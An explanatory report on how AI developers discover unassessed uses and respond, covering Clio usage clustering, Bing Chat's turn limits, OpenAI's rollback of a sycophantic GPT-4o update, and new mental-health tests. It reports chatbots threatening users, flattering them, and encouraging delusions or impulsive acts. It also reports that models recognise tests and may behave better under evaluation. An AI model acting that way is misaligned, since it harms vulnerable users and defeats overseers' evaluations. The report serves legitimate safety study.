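# What AI developers do when they find people using a system in ways its safety assessment did not cover

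## Why a newly found use can undo a safety assessment

People bring all kinds of problems to general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, including a bug in a program, a rash or a quarrel with a husband. Before releasing a system, the developer assesses its safety. Staff, often with outside testers, question the model, score its answers against written standards and decide whether the product is safe enough to offer. After release, some people use the system in ways the assessors never tried. Developers, journalists and regulators have repeatedly found such uses since 2023, and developers' responses have ranged from adding a test to withdrawing the product.

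Most of the assessment consists of running test sets. A test set is a fixed collection of prompts or conversations with a scoring rule, and a person or another AI model judges whether each answer meets the standard. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the usual mix of handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts, and real requests that testers pick because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. That selection is good for finding out what a model does when somebody pushes it hard, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will get a bad answer. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5 release to the next, OpenAI's tests of hard prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.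 Replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations with the new model predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

Models can also tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real requests to a released system. A model that detects the difference may behave better during tests than after release.

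A system can score well on tests and still behave unsafely in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the difference between test results and real behaviour the "evaluation gap" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts. In one of their examples, language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Changing a test's response format can also shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026).

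### A result for some users and some conversations

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions that must hold before a developer can conclude from a test that a system will be safe in use. The test must be large enough to separate a real difference from chance, its inputs must represent those the system will meet after release, and success must carry over to questions outside the test. Adding more questions from the same imagined users helps with the first condition but not the second.

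The safety rating of the same answer can change depending on who those users are. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. An AI grader rated each reply twice on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the person asking and once with a profile of that person written by a health or finance professional. For people in secure circumstances, the profile left the ratings about the same or slightly higher. For highly vulnerable people (little money, poor health, nobody to turn to), it lowered them from 5, "safe", to 3, "somewhat unsafe". Adding personal details to the question so that the model could adapt its reply did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not check the grader against human experts at any significant scale, so the size of the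 drop is uncertain, but ratings fell for all three models in both subjects.

The length of the conversations tested also limits what a result covers. A test made of single questions does not measure what the model does two hours into an argument, when the user has rejected its first four answers. OpenAI's replay method partly addresses this by starting from real conversations with their earlier turns in place, but the new model writes only one reply to each. The method therefore does not measure how the user and the model would go on to affect each other.

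Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written such limits down. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing the same for AI in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". The context includes who can reach the system and how, and the developer has to state its assumptions about use, or context assumptions. If one of these turns out to be false, the test results may be accurate and still fail to support the conclusion, because they describe a different situation from the one the system is in.

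### Why risk can rise while the model stays the same

A model's overall risk depends on the mix of requests it gets, because it handles some kinds well and others badly. When more people start asking for the things it does badly, more people get bad answers, even though the model has not changed. The differences between topics can be large. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), 25% of conversations about relationships contained flattering, over-agreeable replies, compared with 9% of all personal advice conversations.

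Williams and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of a change in use. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the period when its predecessor, GPT-5.2, was in service, and then on conversations from its own period, with the same setup. Across 20 categories of misbehaviour, changing the conversations shifted the measured rate by a factor of up to about 2.5. Part of that shift may come from the earlier replies in those conversations, which different models had written, rather than from what users wanted. Flaws in the simulated environment mattered more and caused the biggest errors in the study, including one forecast that was 21 times too low.

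The ordinary drift of chat traffic over a few months seems to be a moderate problem. It is harder to say how large a problem a sudden change could cause. The study lists several things that change what people ask, including new applications, world events, connections to outside tools and seasonal habits, and it warns against treating its results as evidence about a sudden jump in what a model can do. It also left out business customers, programmers who build on the model directly, and any conversation with a file attached, which together account for a good deal of use.

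### How developers learn of new uses

A company may discover a new use itself, when its abuse investigators follow up suspicious accounts or its analysts sort large volumes of conversations with automated tools. It may also learn of one through user complaints, reporters who try the product or interview people it has hurt, lawsuits that put conversations on the record, or regulators' requests for documents. Discovery through these outside sources tends to be slow and often comes only after someone has been harmed, but it can show what happened after the conversation ended, which can't be learned from chat logs.

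Sorting chats by machine became a recognised method in December 2024, when Anthropic published a tool called Clio. Anthropic could not have staff read millions of private chats, and it could not search for uses it had not thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a procedure in which AI models read the chats instead.

1. A model summarises each conversation by answering a set question, for instance what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
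2. The software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together, and divides them into groups.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, since a small group might expose a person or a small firm.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a short description, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

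Each surviving group is a usage cluster. Clio then arranged thousands of clusters under broader headings, and an analyst could browse them like a map. Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the team already knew. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For safety work, Anthropic ran Clio with some of its privacy layers off. It kept small clusters, skipped the final privacy check and let a few authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts. One run found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio in October 2024 to monitor the launch of a feature that let Claude operate a computer desktop, because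 it did not believe its own testing could have covered everything.

Clio can miss unexpected uses because it finds patterns that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues say that it does not help with rare behaviour, such as one case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. In research runs, where the size filter is on, the results leave out a new use that has few users.

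By 2026 the tool had been renamed Anthropic Insights and had more users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote the questions and received only the totals and descriptions. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people were delegating tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes work, so a safety assessment based on that research would have started from the wrong assumption. When a study finds breaches of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregate results to its safety enforcement team.

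The pilot also showed how easily the tool can mislead. The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic. Like a safety test, a clustering tool can fail on kinds of use it wasn't tried on. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the labels tend to "assume the worst", so that ordinary legal guidance, for example, can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will also produce different clusters. Clusters are therefore leads to follow up, and the company advises against using them to estimate prevalence, the share of conversations with a given feature. It recommends a detector with fixed categories for that.

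Protecting users' privacy makes new uses harder to find. Clio had no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about ways to extract private information from the output of such tools. *Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee but describes groups only through keywords that several conversations share. Privacy testers from Imperial College London could not identify any user in the data from Anthropic's pilot, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies, which will protect people better but hide more of the small, unusual uses.

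### Harmless uses, old risks and new ones

Most unexpected uses are harmless. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which announced the tool, mentions dream interpretation, crossword hints and Dungeons & Dragons among the uses found. If such discoveries call for any change, it may be to loosen the detectors that flag harmful use. Anthropic's had been flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, along with job seekers' requests for help with their own CVs.

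Sometimes a new use carries a risk the developer already knew about. Anthropic already banned sexually explicit content and had detectors for it, but the detectors often missed such material when a user asked for a translation.

A new use with a new risk is the hardest to deal with, because the developer has no test for the harm and so no results to compare. The study by Kempermann and colleagues describes something close to this in its vulnerable people. Safety tests concentrate on dangers such as help with cyberattacks, deception or bias, so a model could pass all of them while giving someone deep in debt advice that only a person with savings could afford to follow. Such a use can be hard to recognise at first, because asking for advice about money looks harmless in a list of clusters, and for most people it is.

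Developers' responses to such findings fall under seven headings.

- New tests: the developer adds prompts or conversations from the new use to its test sets and scores later models on them.
- Retraining: the developer trains the model further, or trains its successor differently, to change how it handles the new kind of request.
- Classifiers: the developer adds or adjusts an automated detector that labels requests or responses, often to block them or send them for review.
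- Account bans: the developer shuts out the people behind a use and leaves the system as it is for everyone else.
- Scope restriction: the developer limits which users, features, topics, places or session lengths the system serves.
- Withdrawal: the developer takes a model or feature out of service, sometimes putting an earlier version back.
- Revision of the safety case: the developer rewrites its argument to take account of the new use, or accepts that the argument no longer holds.

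### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly everything public about how companies find new uses comes from the companies themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI supply most of the detail. They have reasons to be selective. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages developers from releasing usage data, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers disclose only some of what they know about safety problems that arose while they were building a system. A company also has more reason to write about a troubling use if it retrained its model and saw the numbers improve than if it left the use alone. The published cases therefore overrepresent those in which the developer acted, and probably those in which the action seemed to work, so nobody can use them to calculate how often developers act on what they find.

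Outside researchers with access to the data would help. Anthropic says that labs often choose the questions for the analyses they publish, and it left its partners free to publish inconvenient findings. But it chose groups it already knew, excluded business customers, and held back or edited about 2% to 3% of the clusters, mainly those that described how users got around its safeguards. Lawsuits, press investigations and regulators' findings, by contrast, over-represent harm serious enough to reach a court or a newspaper, and they seldom include a count of the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

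## Two fast corrections: Bing Chat's turn limits and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot ten days after releasing it. OpenAI began withdrawing an update to ChatGPT within four days of its release and went back to an older model. Neither company had time to train a better model first.

### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's technology inside Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft launched it as a search assistant on 7 February 2023, in a limited preview to gather feedback from real use (Microsoft, 2023). At first people could chat for as long as they liked, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

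Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reports that people were chatting with the search engine for "social entertainment", a use the company "didn't fully envision". A few sessions lasted two hours. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could repeat itself, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its intended tone. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a harsher account, in which the chatbot made threats and told a columnist for the paper that it loved him.

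Microsoft offered two explanations. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both problems tend to grow with length, because this kind of chatbot processes the earlier conversation again each time it replies. By the twentieth question, its input also includes the previous nineteen, along with any goading they contained.

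On 17 February, Microsoft limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, announcing the change in another post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the old conversation.

The turn limit was a simple scope restriction. It kept people to the kind of conversation Microsoft had tested, without improving the model. A few days later, the Bing team admitted in Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* that long, intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". The company had in effect assumed that people would ask a search chatbot a few questions and leave. When that proved wrong, it limited them to a few questions. Microsoft could apply the limit to everybody without working out which users or topics caused the trouble, and five turns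 was well below the 15 at which it had seen problems. A determined user could still try to provoke a bad reply within five turns, and could start a new session up to ten times a day.

Microsoft justified the limit with usage data showing that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of chats ran to 50 or more messages. The people who lost most had chats between those lengths, such as somebody comparing insurance policies over ten questions, well short of the length at which Bing misbehaved. Microsoft did not say how many of them there were. Many testers asked for longer chats back so that they could search more effectively, and at first their ordinary searches also counted towards the daily allowance. Microsoft later added a turn counter because users could find it hard to tell when a chat was about to be cut off.

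Microsoft then raised the limits in steps. The trade press is the main source for some of these increases, for example Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*.

| When (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21–22 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 7–8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later | 15 | 150 |
| Later still | 20 | 200 |

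Microsoft gave little evidence for these steps. For the first increase, the Bing team cited users' requests and data showing that the new limits would cover most people's natural daily use. It did not announce the move to eight turns, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* relied on users' reports. For the move to ten, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, cited "steady progress with quality of experience" in a tweet that appears in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). The rise to 20 came closest to being tested. Another executive said the company had tried it over a weekend and everything looked fine, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*.

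None of this shows whether Bing had stopped misbehaving in long chats. The question mattered most once the limit reached 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. From then on, the limit no longer kept people out of the risky range, so safety depended on changes to the model. Microsoft's announcements gave no count of bad replies before and after those changes. Mehdi reported in *The New Bing and Edge* that people averaged about three chats per session over the first month. But the software had ended every session at ten turns or fewer for most of that month, so the average is little evidence of how long people would have continued. Raising a limit in small steps is a sensible way to test whether longer chats are safe, since the developer can go back at the first sign of trouble, provided that it counts bad replies at each step.

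### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. OpenAI rolled out a new version on 24 and 25 April. Its *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Users found it absurdly flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model answered that it "has potential". This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of the truth or the user's own interests. The second of OpenAI's two post-mortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

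The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal probably rewarded agreement. This change and others, including changes to memory and newer data, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post-mortem, gave the simpler explanation that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

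Most of the evidence before launch was favourable. The offline tests, run on test sets, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to well-meaning users could pass them. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. People preferred the new version's answers, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return to it daily.

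Some of the staff who test models by talking to them had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning rather than a vague feeling, and the lack of a sycophancy test explains less of the failure. Anthropic had already built such a test in 2022.

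OpenAI says it went ahead because the users who tried the model liked it. The A/B test was a reasonable measure of preference, but users tend to like sycophancy, at least for a few days, so their approval was no evidence that the model was free of it.

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI also wrote that people had started to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. It gave no figures for this increase. Undeserved praise may do a great deal of harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, though it does little to someone who wants a slogan for a bake sale.

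Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded by 26 April that the model "glazes too much", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, because it could do that immediately. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the earlier prompt for the problem. Willison (2025) published leaked copies from before and after the fix in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, and the older one included an instruction to adapt to the user as the conversation went on. A new prompt could only partly correct habits that came from training. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

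### The new release criteria and later launches

The second post-mortem contains a list of changes to how OpenAI decides on a release. The company promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to the checks before release
- give more weight to testers' impressions
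- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy is the easiest to check. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model it released that August, reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its GPT-5 replacement on a test set where lower is better. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which makes a good result on a similar test less impressive. Early trials with real users provided a better check. In those trials, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

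In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health, but its later safety documents contain less information about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026) have no section on it. The company may still test for sycophancy before each release, but outsiders cannot confirm this from these documents.

It is harder to tell whether bad behaviour now blocks launches, since a launch that OpenAI cancelled might leave no public trace. Worse test results have not always stopped a launch. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests, but OpenAI released it in March 2026 after live trials showed no increase in undesirable replies on that subject. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of acceptable replies was 0.901, down from 0.967 for the model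 it replaced. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but launched the model in August, again citing live trials that showed no increase.

OpenAI had again given a favourable live trial more weight than an unfavourable signal. In the 2026 trials, though, it looked for bad replies, whereas in the April 2025 trial it had mainly recorded what users liked. It also had some reason to trust live data over hard prompts for estimating how often bad replies occur, since Williams and colleagues found that such prompts predict this poorly. But conversations about self-harm are rare, and a small trial may include too few of them to reveal an increase. OpenAI published neither the size of the trials nor the counts, and said in both documents that it would investigate why the two kinds of evidence disagreed.

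The simulated conversations are an improvement because the simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the exchange can go wrong gradually, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. Microsoft's internal testing missed this kind of gradual problem in 2023. OpenAI has also introduced alignment tests that can stop even its own staff from using a new model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. The results in that document mostly concern whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authority, so they are weak evidence about flattery.

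OpenAI's announcements became somewhat more specific. In February 2026, it told users that an update would make answers "more measured and grounded in tone", and in March that another would cut down on teaser-style phrasing. Neither announcement lists known limitations, although OpenAI had listed them for a voice update in June 2025. The release notes up to August 2026 do not mention an opt-in alpha phase.

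### Buying time and going back

Microsoft could not have rolled Bing Chat back, because the chatbot had no earlier version to restore. The turn limit gave the company time to work on the model while the preview continued. A turn limit would have done little for OpenAI, since GPT-4o could flatter people in its first reply. But OpenAI had an earlier version that people had used for about a month, and could restore it in a day.

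Rolling back an update reverses the change in the model but not any change in how people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that personal advice grows from 2% to 10% of conversations while an update raises the share of those conversations with harmful flattery from 10% to 20%. Harmful conversations then rise from 0.2% to 2% of the total. Rolling back the update lowers them to 1%, which is half the peak but still five times the level when the developer last judged the older model acceptable.

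The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The sycophancy scores published with GPT-5 compare it with the most recent GPT-4o. The release notes list only one change to GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5's release, to help it call the image generator, so the restored model seems to have scored nearly three times as badly for sycophancy as GPT-5.

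The restored GPT-4o remained the default for a little over three months, and OpenAI did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. In March, before the withdrawn update, Altman and other executives had already received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. It did not sort the cases by model version, so it is unclear from them how much harm the restored model did, but it describes such conversations throughout the spring and summer, long after the rollback.

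A smaller rollback soon afterwards suited its problem better. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The company was already measuring that fault in live use, so it had reason to expect fewer flags from the older version. It had no such measurement in April for flattery in personal conversations. To establish that the March version of GPT-4o was safe for people seeking personal advice, OpenAI would have needed a sycophancy test that its staff were still building.

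## ChatGPT users in distress: new permanent tests

After OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, some people kept turning to ChatGPT during mental-health crises. On 26 August 2025, the company admitted that its safeguards could fail these users. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the safeguards worked best in short exchanges, but "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

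OpenAI had planned to write about this later, but did so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine has sued the company, alleging that an earlier version of ChatGPT helped him plan suicidal behaviour, according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025). In a wrongful-death suit over a US teenager, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. If a chatbot's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, it could do both, urging someone to get help early on and assisting with a plan later.

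Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and to steer people towards help, and classifiers blocked replies that broke the rules. But the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and the protections focused on people who talked about hurting themselves. OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as playful and encourage it. The company had in effect assumed that a user in danger would mention self-harm, and in a fairly short conversation.

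### Defining and counting the cases

Two months later OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described how the company had worked to fix this. The company followed five steps in each of three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance.

1. Map the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. Start to measure them with tests, real conversations and research on users.
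3. Ask outside experts in mental health and safety to review the definitions and policies.
4. Train the model further and change the product around it.
5. Measure again, and repeat the work where needed.

In the first step, OpenAI wrote guides that it calls taxonomies. Each describes a kind of sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. The one on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the wider project by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach.

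OpenAI published sample responses showing how it wanted the model to behave. In one, a distressed user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model tells him plainly that no aircraft can do that, but doesn't call him crazy. It then guides him through a calming exercise and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. In another, a user says she prefers talking to AI over real people. The model thanks her and replies that it is there to add to what people give her, not to replace them.

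OpenAI also estimated how many people these guides concern. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so the first group would be about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so these numbers can't be added together.

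The shares of all messages were 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for attachment. The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking, whereas the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so the share of users who show any sign is probably above 0.15%. OpenAI called all these figures initial estimates and warned that, because such conversations are so rare, a small change in the detector can change the result a lot.

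### One update, three sizes of improvement

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. It then measured the improvement by estimating how often the model gave bad replies in production traffic, running automated tests on difficult conversations, and asking clinicians to rate replies in such conversations.

| | Production traffic: fall in replies that break the guides | Automated tests: share of replies that comply | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies |
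|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% (n = 677) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% (n = 507) |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o |
| Sample | not published | over 1,000 conversations per area | 1,814 in total, apparently replies |

The automated scores look the most impressive partly because they are reported in a different unit. In the mental-health test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. The relative drop was 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. Even when all the results are expressed as relative drops, the clinicians found the smallest improvement in every area.

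The choice of baseline makes this harder to explain. In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gave 100 poor replies, GPT-5 would have given at most 75, and a further cut of 65% would leave about 26. Clinicians comparing the October model with GPT-4o should therefore have found a drop of roughly 74%, but they found 39%. This is only a rough check, because the conversations and definitions differed, but the clinicians' comparison covered a longer period of progress, so their figure ought to have been larger than 65%.

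Some of the rise from 27% to 92% probably comes from how OpenAI chose the test conversations. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. A model tested on a collection of its own failures will score badly, and almost any different model will look better by comparison.

OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to score it, so a high automated score shows that the model has learned to follow the guides, but not that the guides describe good care. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence on whether they do, even though the clinicians came from the network that advised OpenAI.

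But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree half the time. Such disagreement tends to make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each rater misjudges 15% of good replies and 15% of bad ones, which would produce agreement of about 75%. If the true share of bad replies fell from 50% to 10%, the raters would report a fall from 50% to 22%, so an 80% reduction would look like a 56% reduction. The clinicians' figures may therefore understate the change, while the automated scores probably overstate it.

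The traffic figure comes closest to what users experienced, but it reflects other changes besides the retraining. OpenAI had also begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. The company attributes the 65% drop for self-harm to the new safeguards and the new model together. It did not publish the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how many bad replies remained.

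### What the asterisks mean

In the addendum's table, the August model scores 0.273 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance. Both scores have an asterisk because the tests did not exist in August, and OpenAI ran them on that model afterwards. OpenAI therefore did not know at launch that the model would fail nearly three-quarters of the mental-health test. By late August, it did have some other measure of replies in mental-health emergencies, on which it based its comparison with GPT-4o.

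The table's two self-harm rows have no asterisks. The scores rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for conversations about intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 for requests for instructions. Neither row matches the rise from 77% to 91% that OpenAI announced the same day, so those figures must come from a different set of conversations or a different way of scoring. In a later system card, for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, OpenAI instead used the asterisk to mark a statistically significant change from the previous model.

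OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered self-harm. This is the most lasting part of its response, because standard tests can show whether the next model brings the problem back, while a turn limit or a rollback deals with only one model.

OpenAI's new tests showed a possible problem almost at once. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on mental health, down from 0.944 for the October model, and 0.945 on emotional reliance, down from 0.986. In small live trials, the new model did slightly better than the October one on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway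 and promised to investigate. The following month it reported that GPT-5.2 had improved on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, so the company seems to have acted on the results.

The same document shows that OpenAI's October repair retrained only the default model. GPT-5 Thinking, the slower version that reasons before it answers, scored 0.466 for mental health, and its GPT-5.1 successor scored 0.684. Rerouting sensitive conversations may have protected some people who had chosen the slower model, but GPT-5 Thinking itself still failed often on this test.

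The scores of unchanged models also moved. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in October and 0.688 sixteen days later. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. Anyone tracking a model's progress has to compare scores within one document, because scores can differ more between documents than between models.

### Clinicians who tested it themselves

In December 2025 eWeek, citing The Guardian, reported that psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK had tested the free version of ChatGPT. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist talked to it while playing patients with various conditions. One character called himself the next Einstein and described an invention called "Digitospirit". ChatGPT went along with it and offered to model investments in a related cryptocurrency. Another character said he was invincible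 and could walk through traffic, and ChatGPT congratulated him on his "god-mode energy". When a character spoke of purifying himself and his wife with fire, ChatGPT did not object at first and mentioned the emergency services only after he had gone further.

The invincible man closely resembles the sleepless driver in OpenAI's August announcement, which promised an update that would bring the driver back to reality. The role-plays show that the failure could still happen, but a handful of conversations by two people cannot show how often. They are also consistent with OpenAI's own figures, since cutting bad replies by 65% to 80% leaves 20% to 35% of them.

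Critics in eWeek said much the same about OpenAI's evidence, complaining that the company offered reassurance without clear figures for how ChatGPT performs in real crises. Officials and experts called for independent testing. OpenAI defended itself by pointing to the 65% to 80% reduction, its work with more than 170 clinicians, and the routing of high-risk conversations to safer models, but this defence relies on the measurements the critics could not check.

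### Danger that appears gradually

OpenAI first claimed to have dealt with long conversations in October 2025. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations in which people asked outright for instructions for self-harm or suicide. But people may also reveal a plan in pieces, for example by describing despair in one message and asking an ordinary question about a medicine fifty messages later. The question looks harmless unless the model connects it with what came before.

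OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes training the model to use earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request. OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries" for signs that are scattered over several conversations. These are short factual notes about earlier events that may matter, written by a separate model trained to reason about safety. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much history to include and how long that history should count.

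In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting scores or sample sizes for these results. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier share was at most two-thirds, since any higher share would have risen above 100%. The model would then have failed at least a third of these deliberately hard conversations some months after OpenAI reported 95% reliability on explicit requests.

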